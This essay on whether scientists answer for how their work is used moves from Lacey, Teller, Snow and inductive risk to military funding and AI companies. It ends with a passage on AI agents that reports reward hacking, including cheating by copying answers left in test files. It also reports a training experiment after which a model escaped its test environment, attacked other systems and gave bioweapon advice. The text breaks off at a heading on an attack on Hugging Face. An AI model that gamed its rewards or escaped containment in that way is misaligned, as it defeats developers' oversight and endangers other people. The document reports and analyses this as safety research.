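The philosopher Hugh Lacey has built a theory of science on distinctions of this kind. He calls the first claim impartiality. In *Values and the Conduct of Science*, Lacey (1999) says scientists should accept a theory only for its cognitive merits, such as how well it fits the data and how much it explains, and not because of moral or social values. He uses "neutrality" for a version of the second claim, in which people of every reasonable moral outlook can find accepted theories that serve their aims. "Even-handedness" is a less confusing name for it. He adds a third idea, autonomy, which holds that scientists should direct their work without outside interference. This is a different claim from saying that scientists aren't responsible for how their work is used, though many scientists defend both.

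Lacey accepts impartiality but denies that modern science is even-handed. He illustrates this with two questions about farming. One is how to produce the largest possible crop under conditions that farmers can reproduce widely. The other is how to grow a crop so that everybody in the region eats well, local people keep control of their farming, and the land stays healthy. Researchers can test answers to both questions. Biotechnologists mostly study the first, while agroecologists, who study farms as whole systems, work on the second. A researcher's values can properly influence which question she takes up, but only the evidence should decide the answer.

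If most researchers take up the first question, science will gradually serve large commercial growers better than villagers, even if every published result is true. The imbalance can also keep a belief from being tested. Supporters of biotechnology often assume that no other kind of farming could feed the world, but Lacey points out that nobody can check this without studying the alternatives.

A single fact, such as the boiling point of water, is neutral in the sense that anyone can use it. But the choice of which questions to study can still be biased, and a farmer may need knowledge that nobody has looked for. Lacey keeps even-handedness as an aim, which scientists could approach by pursuing more kinds of research, but it is a poor description of current science.

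He also limits autonomy, because he ranks human well-being above scientific knowledge. He would forbid animal experiments that serve morally abhorrent projects, such as "improving" biological weapons. But he would leave enforcement to scientific institutions unless they had clearly failed at it.

### The case for leaving the use to others

In March 1950, a few weeks after Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, Teller published *Back to the Laboratories* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wrote that scientists should find out how the laws of nature work and how those laws can "serve the human will". He held that the American people and their chosen representatives should decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, and whether and how to use it. Teller was also trying to recruit physicists. He reminded them that hydrogen bombs would not produce themselves, and complained that they had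 been on a "honeymoon with mesons", the particles then in fashion. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Edward Teller* reprints the passage on scientists' responsibilities.

His main argument is democratic. There were about 150 million Americans, and nobody had elected the few hundred physicists who understood the bomb. Mather made the same point that February, writing that nothing would be gained if American scientists "suddenly decide they are master politicians". Oppenheimer (1948) agreed in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, a lecture he had given the year before, that studying physics does not produce philosopher-kings. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski also saw a danger in the public's attitude, arguing in *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* that people who hate scientists are trying to shift their own responsibility for decisions onto others. Voters who blame physicists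 for the bomb can avoid asking why they supported the governments that ordered it.

The democratic argument is a good one against letting scientists veto a weapon, but a scientist who turns down a job does not veto it. The government can hire somebody else, and voters can still want the weapon. Only an organised refusal by nearly everyone with the necessary skill would come close to a veto. Teller's argument also assumes that the people decide. Most Americans approved of Truman's decision, but officials had debated it largely in secret, and the public had not read the advisers' report.

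Teller himself tried to influence Truman's decision by campaigning for the bomb. The magazine that published his *Should the Scientist Be King?* introduced him by saying that no scientist of the twentieth century had been more involved in politics. Like any citizen, he had the right to campaign, and so did the physicists who opposed him.

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had taught Oppenheimer, defended the scientist's freedom on different grounds. He told Time magazine in 1948, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." In *Scientists and Social Responsibility*, published the same year, he wrote that understanding nature takes everything a person has, and that "man can dare to accept no handicaps". If he had to make sure people used his discoveries only for good, he argued, he would have to spend his life forecasting their uses and lobbying in Washington, and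 he was competent at neither.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher who has done much to revive this debate, finds two arguments in Bridgman. The first is that knowledge is worth pursuing whatever the consequences, which hardly anyone would accept. The second is that holding scientists responsible for the consequences of their work would burden them so heavily that society would lose more than it gained. *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) proposes a third reading, in which only the values of science count within science, but scientists remain free to weigh everything else as citizens.

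Jalloh's reading fits Bridgman's life better than the other two. In 1939 Bridgman announced that he would no longer discuss his experiments with citizens of totalitarian states. The Harvard Crimson's *The Press* carried a protest that scientific truth can never belong to one nation. During the war he measured how uranium and plutonium behave under great pressure, which helped the designers of the Nagasaki bomb, and in 1955 he signed a manifesto against nuclear war. He clearly thought about who would use his results. But Jalloh's reading gives little support to the claim that researchers aren't responsible for how their results are used. When Bridgman acted as a citizen, closing his laboratory to some visitors and opening it to the Army, he was also a scientist deciding what to do with his work.

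Bridgman also feared political control. The Society for Freedom in Science (1953), founded by scientists in Britain in 1940, held that science can bring its full benefits only in "an atmosphere of freedom". Soviet biology is the best evidence for this. Stalin's government backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and suppressed the subject in 1948. The damage came from officials who dictated conclusions, so the episode is a strong reason to protect impartiality but a much weaker reason to excuse a physicist from thinking about who will use a result.

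The hardest objection for critics of neutrality is that the uses of research are difficult to foresee. Oppenheimer said in his lecture that no scientist can hope to judge what his research will eventually produce for other people, except that sound work will produce knowledge. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike purpose for the theory of numbers or was likely to for many years. Armies now protect their messages with codes based on it, but the number theorists of Hardy's day cannot reasonably be held responsible for that. The objection applies much less to Los Alamos, where the staff knew they were building a bomb. Oppenheimer seems to have felt the difference, because he said in the same lecture that physicists "have known sin".

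### Snow against the division of moral labour

The British novelist C. P. Snow attacked the idea that research is neutral in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1960. Snow had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official. He described a "division of moral labor" in which scientists make the tools, politicians decide how to use them, and scientists say they are sorry if the tools are used badly. He saw this as a way for scientists to opt out of responsibility, and compared them to economists of the early nineteenth century such as David Ricardo, who in his view had stopped seeing the misery around them.

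Snow said that it was hard to find the statements that would prove the doctrine wrong, that people "nearly all feel intuitively" that such comfortable categories are a trap, and that he could offer only "a few sighting shots". The comparison with Ricardo will persuade only those who already think Ricardo was blind, but the lecture also contains three arguments that readers can assess.

Snow argued first that science has a moral component at its core, because nobody can find out what is true without being honest with himself and others. On this view, the thousands of scientists who report their results truthfully are behaving morally. Snow was too hopeful in thinking that fraud was vanishingly rare. When Daniele Fanelli combined surveys of scientists in 2009, about 2 percent admitted having fabricated or falsified data at least once. Even so, most scientists treat honesty as a duty. Impartiality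 is therefore itself a moral rule, so science can't be free of every value. But this doesn't show that scientists are responsible for how their work is used. A gunsmith may be scrupulously honest about his measurements and still think that only his customers are responsible for what they shoot.

Snow next argued from his own career. He respected the scientists who had made the atomic bomb for fear of a German one, and he had become an official for similar reasons. But he compared such work to a "moral escalator" that people may not be able to leave. Soldiers must obey, he argued, while scientists must question and sometimes rebel, and scientists who became soldiers without uniforms gave up part of that duty without noticing. He said that he himself had begun to hide behind the institution and was "losing the power to say no". This is only his testimony, but it agrees with what Feynman and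 Wilson remembered of Los Alamos. It also bears on Teller's proposal, because someone who has always left the decision to others may be unable to take it back when those others decide badly.

Snow's last argument was that scientists' knowledge gave them a duty to say what they knew, even if it made them unpopular. Unlike ordinary citizens and most politicians, physicists knew from experience that plutonium was fairly easy to make and could work out how many engineers a country needed to build bombs. Snow considered their duty different in kind from a citizen's.

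A duty to warn is the best supported of Snow's conclusions. People generally think that someone who sees a crack in a bridge should tell the drivers, and the duty is stronger if nobody else can see the crack. Snow went further and told his audience it was certain that, without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years and some of those bombs would go off within ten.

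China did test a bomb in 1964. The American, Soviet and British governments had signed a partial test ban the year before, so nobody can say exactly what would have happened without one. But they kept testing underground, the arms race accelerated, and still no nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since he spoke. As a scientist, he knew how long it takes to make plutonium, but not how governments would behave once they had it. Teller and Oppenheimer were right to worry about experts who extend their scientific authority to political questions, and a scientist who warns the public should make clear which part of the warning is physics.

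### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner thought that impartiality, which even Snow's argument supports, hid a moral decision. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. No evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake, and the harm it would cause, inductive risk.

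Suppose that acting on a hypothesis brings a benefit *B* if the act is safe and a loss *L* if it isn't, while doing nothing brings neither. If the probability of harm is *p*, acting is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average, so it is better than doing nothing only when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the benefit and the loss are equal, one should act whenever harm is less likely than not, but if the loss is 999 times the benefit, one should act only if the probability of harm is below one in a thousand.

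In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the same kind of calculation against Rudner. He imagined testing a batch of polio vaccine, a topical example because in 1955 vaccine from one American manufacturer had contained live virus and paralysed about 200 people. Suppose the test leaves a 1 percent chance that the batch is bad. If the batch is meant for pet monkeys, the loss might be nine times the benefit, so the threshold is 10 percent and a vet can use it. If it is meant for children, the loss might be 999 times the benefit, so the threshold is 0.1 percent and a doctor should throw it away. The ratios here are invented, but the evidence is the same in both cases. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the 1 percent and leave others to decide what to do with it. Nobody can say how much harm a mistake about a general scientific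 law would do, because people will rely on the law in countless different choices.

Rudner had expected this reply. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1 percent, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was good enough. His answer is clever but not decisive, because a person can be 99 percent confident of something without first accepting a theory about her own confidence.

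*The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but repairs it for scientists who advise governments by considering the form in which they have to report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, asks its authors to use fixed terms such as "likely", which means a probability of at least 66 percent. An expert whose estimate is between 60 and 75 percent has to choose whether to use the word, and she can reasonably consider which mistake would be worse.

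Douglas's answer to Jeffrey is more fundamental, because it concerns choices that scientists make before they have any probability to report. In a 2000 article, she described a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, an industrial poison. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours in 1978, and others who examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 reached different counts. Some slides were borderline, and any risk calculated from the data depends on how the pathologists classified them. Counting every borderline slide as a tumour makes it more likely that regulators will restrict a chemical needlessly, while counting none makes it more likely that people will fall ill.

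Defenders of Jeffrey's view, such as the philosopher Gregor Betz, reply that scientists can hedge. The pathologist could report a range, or say which slides were doubtful. She should do this where it matters, and it often removes the problem. But a large study involves hundreds of small judgements, and hedging them all would make the report of little use to the people who asked for it.

Douglas therefore wants scientists to weigh the "potential social and ethical consequences of error" (from her 2009 book, quoted in *Inductive Risk*) and set the burden of proof accordingly. She allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but never to count as evidence. A pathologist who hates the chemical industry, for example, may not treat that hatred as a reason to report tumours. This limit preserves most of what Lacey wanted from impartiality. His own rule requires a theory to show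 its merits "to a suitably high degree", which means someone has to decide what degree is suitable.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Rudner wrote that it would be instructive to know how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they went ahead. He wondered whether they had consciously considered the question.

Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they are hot enough. At a meeting in Berkeley in July 1942, Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb would start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere, or through the hydrogen in the sea. Bethe soon found that this was extremely unlikely, because the heated air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it. Oppenheimer nevertheless travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who then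 led the work. In *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled that they agreed nobody should make the bomb without firmly concluding that it could not explode the air or the sea.

The figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine article published in 1959. Compton's own book doesn't give one. By Buck's account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. There are good reasons to doubt this, since Buck was reporting a conversation about events seventeen years earlier, and no known wartime calculation produced a probability. The physicists compared the energy that fusion would supply with the energy the air would lose. Bethe insisted in 1976 that there had never been any chance of ignition and that Buck had misunderstood.

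Even if Compton never used the figure of three in a million, it shows what such a threshold would imply. That limit is right only if the loss is about 333,000 times the benefit. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size amounts to an average of 6,900 deaths. Someone who expected the bomb to save hundreds of thousands of lives by ending the war might accept that. But the end of the world would also prevent every later birth. Physics can't settle whether to count those future lives, but if one includes 100 billion of them, the same risk amounts to an average loss of about 300,000 lives, and the case for accepting it becomes much weaker.

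A calculation can also be wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there was one chance in a thousand that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and one chance in a hundred that the air would burn if they had. The risk would then be ten in a million, over three times Compton's supposed limit, even if the calculation showed no risk at all. Mistakes of this kind did happen. In March 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini to yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen, according to a caption in the Bulletin's reprint of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). They had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

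Several physicists checked the work on atmospheric ignition, which made a mistake less likely. Teller and two colleagues wrote it up in 1946, a year after the first test. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they still called for further study because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Teller also liked to tell how Robert Serber, when Teller asked him before the first test, said he would take a second bottle of whiskey if some unknown effect set off the atmosphere.

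Bridgman was less relaxed. Before the Bikini tests of 1946, one of them underwater, he wrote to Bethe that the argument against the ocean exploding might be weak. If the public later found out that scientists had taken "a stupendous chance" without doing everything they could to rule it out, people might turn against science and suppress its freedom. He said this worried him more than the explosion, which "would not very much affect a world of dead men". His reason was peculiar, but he was asking for what Rudner and Douglas recommend, a higher standard of evidence where a mistake would be worse. Bridgman was the best-known defender of the scientist's freedom, yet he did not think scientists could judge evidence without considering the consequences of being wrong.

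### Judging an AI model safe enough

Companies that release AI models now face a version of Rudner's problem. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used before. The company's rules required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model could give this help, but could no longer clearly rule it out as it had for earlier models.

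The arithmetic of inductive risk explains this. Suppose that dropping the extra safeguards would bring a benefit of 1 if the model is harmless, because they cost money and sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists, and a loss of 199 if the model is dangerous. The company should then drop them only if the probability of danger is below 0.5 percent. An evaluator who puts that probability at 5 percent believes that the model is very probably harmless, but she should still want the safeguards. Her belief that the model is safe is compatible with a decision to treat it as unsafe.

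On Jeffrey's view, the evaluator should report her 5 percent and let someone else choose the threshold. That division is attractive here because the company gets most of the benefit of a release, while strangers would bear most of the loss. A regulator might well put the loss at 1,999 instead of 199, which would lower the threshold to 0.05 percent. But the 5 percent depends on many earlier choices, including which tasks to test, how hard to try to get the model to do its best, and how much help counts as "significant". A test that is too easy will make harmless models look dangerous, and evaluators who put too little effort into drawing out a model's abilities will miss real dangers. These choices resemble the pathologists' decisions about borderline slides, so outsiders need to see them as well as the final number to judge a company's estimate.

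### What a researcher answers for

Of the three claims, impartiality is the most defensible, if it means only that nobody may treat a wish as evidence. It can't mean that scientists should ignore the consequences of error when they decide how much evidence they need. Science is not even-handed in practice, because people have studied some questions far more than others.

The claim that researchers aren't responsible for how their work is used is too broad but partly right. Douglas argues that scientists have the same general duties as everyone else, including not to be reckless or negligent. A reckless person knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, and a negligent one fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. This standard answers Bridgman's complaint about forecasting, because a physicist has to consider only what a competent colleague could foresee at the time. Nobody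 could have foreseen what Hardy missed.

Under this standard, the scientists who worked on fission differ in their responsibility. In December 1938, Hahn and Strassmann were trying to identify the products of a reaction and had no reason to expect a weapon. By the following spring, Joliot had read Szilard's letter warning that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, so he is responsible for his decision to publish, though that doesn't make him guilty. A fair judgement would depend on how reasonable his grounds for publishing were in 1939. The designers at Los Alamos knew the purpose of their work, so they need a defence other than uncertainty, such as the danger from Germany or the lives they expected to save.

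Teller was right that the decision to build a hydrogen bomb did not belong to physicists. But an elected government's authority to order a weapon does not oblige any particular person to design it, or excuse the designer from justifying her work. Teller's own division of labour also depends on scientists speaking up, because elected representatives can't decide sensibly about a danger nobody has explained to them.

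## Who pays for research and who uses it

Researchers can most easily disclaim responsibility for how their work is used when the user is a stranger who turns up later. But much research has a likely user from the start, because that user is paying for it. A physicist with a Navy contract may be honest and curious, choose her own problems and publish what she finds, and the Navy can still get the physics it needs by funding some proposals and rejecting others. People who say that technology has its own logic sometimes mean this influence of funders.

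A funder can affect which questions researchers ask without affecting the answers. The US Army paid for firing tables to aim its guns, and it had no reason to want the tables to be wrong. A drug company, however, profits when a trial favours its product. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined earlier comparisons of drug and medical-device studies for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. They found that studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results about 27 percent more often than other studies did. Sponsors can get such results without falsifying anything. For example, a company can test its new drug against too small a dose of an old one, which can make the new drug look better than it is even if the researchers report the results accurately.

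A funder's interest in a result is a reason to check it, and a stronger one when the funder wants a particular answer, but it doesn't make the result false. Someone who dismisses a finding only because the Army paid for it hasn't found anything wrong with it.

### American physics after 1945

The historian Paul Forman made the best-known case that a funder redirected a whole science. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), he argued that military money turned American physics towards techniques and devices that the armed services could use, while physicists still believed they set their own course. By his figures, which Kaiser (2020) gives in the lecture slides *Physics in the 20th Century*, the military supplied 96 percent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954.

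Researchers in quantum electronics build clocks, amplifiers and lasers that use the radiation emitted by atoms and molecules. Charles Townes, who helped to found the field, worked in a Columbia University laboratory that the armed services funded. He also chaired a Navy committee on ways to generate very short radio waves, which the services hoped to use in radar and communications and Townes wanted for studying molecules. In April 1951, on the morning of a committee meeting in Washington, he thought of the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Nobody had ordered him to invent it. This fits Forman's argument, because the services did not need to give orders if they could support physicists who were already curious about things the services would find useful.

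The historian Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, agrees with Forman about who paid. He puts government spending on research and development at about $1 billion a year by the late 1940s, mainly through the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, and calls defence-related agencies the principal patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957. That figure covers far more than university physics, so it isn't directly comparable with Forman's percentages. Physicists clearly had few other sources of funding. The National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950 to support civilian research, had $3.5 million for its first full year.

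Kevles denies that military money diverted physics from a purer course, because he thinks no purer physics existed. He points out that physics flourished and diversified under military patronage. Particle physics, which had little obvious military use, grew along with microelectronics, which had a great deal. Physicists also influenced their patrons. From 1951 they had a committee with access to the White House, through which they helped speed up the missile programme.

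Kevles has a good objection to Forman's word "distorting", which suggests that physics had a proper course to follow. But Forman's causal claim doesn't need that word. It needs only the second half of the substitution test, which here means asking what the same physicists would have done under a different funder, without assuming that either course was the pure one.

The two historians agree about who paid, so the funding shares don't show which of them is right. It would help to know which proposals the military turned down, and what physicists did when their funder changed. One comparison is with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve European countries founded in 1954 under a convention that rules out work for military purposes. Its physicists built much the same kinds of accelerator as the Americans and studied the same particles. That supports Kevles on particle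 physics, though the Europeans did not choose independently, since they were partly trying to catch up with American laboratories.

Another comparison comes from 1969, when Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research not directly related to a military function. Historians can trace whether physicists who moved to civilian grants also changed their subjects. If most kept the same ones, that would support Kevles less than it seems to, because by then they had spent twenty years training students and buying equipment for the subjects the military had favoured.

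Forman's claim that physicists believed they were free is also open to question. Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security*, published in Physics Today, that for fifteen years national security had accounted in some way for much of American physical research and a high proportion of physicists' working hours. Physicists who read the magazine would almost certainly have known this. They could still have believed, as Townes had reason to, that they had chosen the particular problem they were working on. According to an essay in Berfrois, historians still trade sharp remarks over Forman's argument, and scholars of the Cold War easily slip into assigning heroism and blame.

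### Von Neumann's Princeton computer

Von Neumann built his computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which had no laboratories and no military purpose. The Institute and the electronics company RCA provided some of the early funding, but the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for most of the project. In the summer of 1951, before the Institute had announced that the computer was ready, the machine ran a calculation for the hydrogen bomb day and night for about sixty days. The public dedication followed in June 1952.

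Meteorologists shared the Princeton computer with the weapons designers. Starting in 1946, the Navy paid for a group at the Institute, later led by Jule Charney, that tried to forecast the weather by calculation. The group made its first computed forecasts in 1950 on the Army's ENIAC, which was built to calculate firing tables, because the Princeton computer wasn't finished. In 1955 Norman Phillips used the Princeton computer to simulate about a month of the atmosphere's circulation, and today's climate models descend from that experiment. Nils Barricelli, also a visitor to the Institute, used spare hours at night to study evolution with patterns of numbers that copied themselves.

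The same computer could simulate both bombs and weather because both involve moving fluids, which mathematicians can approximate with similar step-by-step methods. The funders' needs explain why such a machine existed by 1951 and why it ran the bomb calculation first. Those needs did not affect whether Charney's forecasts were right, which anyone could check against the next day's weather.

Von Neumann and his colleagues also sent their design reports to other institutions, instead of keeping them secret or patenting the machine. Los Alamos built a version for weapons work, and universities and institutes in Illinois, Sweden and Israel built others for general science. Military money therefore paid for much of the world's early civilian computing.

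Britain's experience suggests that science did not need the hydrogen bomb to get its computers. Maurice Wilkes's EDSAC, a computer for researchers at the University of Cambridge, was working in May 1949, two years before the Princeton machine. Part of its funding came from J. Lyons, a company that ran tea shops and wanted a computer for its accounts. But Wilkes had taken his basic design from von Neumann's 1945 report on a successor to ENIAC, and the Army had also paid for that work.

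### Computer vision and surveillance

Companies now have a position in AI something like the one the military had in American physics. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, companies made nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. Universities produced most notable models until about 2014. The parallel is only a rough one, because these figures cover who made the models, while Forman's cover who paid for research.

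Machine-learning researchers once wrote little about how their work would be used. In 2022 Abeba Birhane and colleagues published a study of 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. Most of the papers emphasised qualities such as performance and efficiency. Only 15 percent connected the work to a societal need, and 1 percent discussed possible harm. The sample predates 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Some researchers may also have thought about harm without discussing it in their papers.

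In a later study, published in Nature in 2025, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues examined what happened to computer vision research after publication. Computer vision is the branch of AI that interprets images. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* notes that it can help with driverless cars, protein design and climate models as well as surveillance. The researchers traced more than 19,000 papers from a long-running conference to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Nature Asia (2025) reports that in a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people.

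The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to LatestLY. Birhane also objected to the field's use of "object" as a general term that often means people. A reader could assume that a paper about tracking objects is about parcels when its main use is to follow pedestrians.

These findings are good evidence that computer-vision research has supplied the makers of surveillance technology, but weaker evidence that surveillance was its purpose. A system that extracts data about people might be used to identify protesters or to stop a car before it hits a child. Patent applicants cite papers partly because they have to describe earlier work, and many patented inventions never become products. The fivefold rise is in a count, so it may partly reflect the enormous growth of computer vision over the same years. To show that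 funders had steered the field, researchers would also need to compare projects with different funding sources.

Governments can restrict a use of research even when it is heavily funded. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet and security cameras to build recognition databases, and restricted live face recognition by the police in public places, although the underlying research is still available there. But laws like these usually come after the research has made surveillance cheap, and by then police forces and companies have reasons to oppose them.

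AI researchers seem to distinguish between uses of their work. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to other military work, especially logistics. These views are hard to reconcile with the idea that only the user is responsible. However, the respondents were judging work on a named application, so they could still have believed that more general research is neutral. They also answered before large language models had become useful to armies.

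### Who may set limits on a military AI model

A company that sells AI to a government may want to limit how the government uses it. In 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use its AI, and the dispute went to court.

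The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

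Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Anthropic had built and tested Claude, so its opinion on the model's reliability deserves some weight, but it has no special authority on the surveillance question, which is mostly a judgement about law and politics.

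Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Congress had created the supply chain risk label to protect military systems from sabotage. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

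Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Teller had said much the same about physicists and the hydrogen bomb. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Suppliers can also change their rules without consulting the public, as Google did, and an army that relied on several suppliers would have to plan around several sets of rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that operations depend on. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call them in real time to ask for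 an exception.

However, if a company refuses to sell on certain terms, the government can still buy elsewhere. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The elected government also includes Congress, and a contract for "all lawful uses" lets the executive do whatever Congress has not yet forbidden. If Congress has never considered mass surveillance by AI, it is hard to say that voters have approved it. Nobody elected Anthropic either, but its limits applied only to customers who had agreed to them, and Congress could still legislate.

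The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts ruled. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that nothing supported the fear of sabotage, since Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "we are very close here".

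On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) prints part of the majority's opinion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term, so the majority concluded that the refusal, not the company's speech, had caused the exclusion. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the Pentagon's action.

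The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said that whether it was a risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is reasonable from a customer's point of view, because a model that refuses an order causes the same trouble whatever its maker's motives. It is less clear why this reasoning should apply only to Anthropic. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. An analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude raised real concerns about a supplier's reliability but found serious legal problems in how Trump and Hegseth had acted.

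The appeals ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, though other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would put companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

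## AI systems that act on their own

In the year that Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over who may tell an AI model what to do, models from several companies took steps that nobody had told them to take. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser. It receives a goal and selects its own steps towards it, sometimes over several days, whereas a bomb has no aims and stays where its owners put it until they use it. People who say that a technology like this has its own logic can therefore mean it almost literally. Oberdiek's complaint that Ellul treated technique as a person is weaker here, because an agent does select means to an end. But people still choose its goal, its training and the computer it runs on. Words such as "tried" describe how an agent behaves and don't imply that it has feelings.

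### Training by reward

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model so that the steps behind high scores become more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, and a model can raise its score without achieving their goal. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

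Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard programming task. Ten succeed honestly, and twenty get full marks by copying an answer that somebody left in the test files. Training strengthens whatever led to those thirty full marks, two-thirds of which came from cheating. If the task is impossible, only cheating can earn full marks, so it is the only approach that training can strengthen.

Developers can penalise the cheating they detect. Suppose an undetected cheat gets the full mark of 1 point and a detected cheat loses 1 point. If developers detect a share *d* of cheats, cheating scores 1 − 2*d* points on average. An honest attempt at an impossible task scores nothing, so cheating has the higher average score until developers detect half of it. But if the model can get half a point by reporting that the task is broken, developers need to detect only a quarter. OpenAI is now adding rewards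 for stopping safely and for identifying broken tasks.

To test how far a habit of cheating can spread, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training, which is good evidence that the training made the difference. However, the researchers had selected only defective tasks, and another AI model simulated the systems under attack.

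### The attack on Hugging Face

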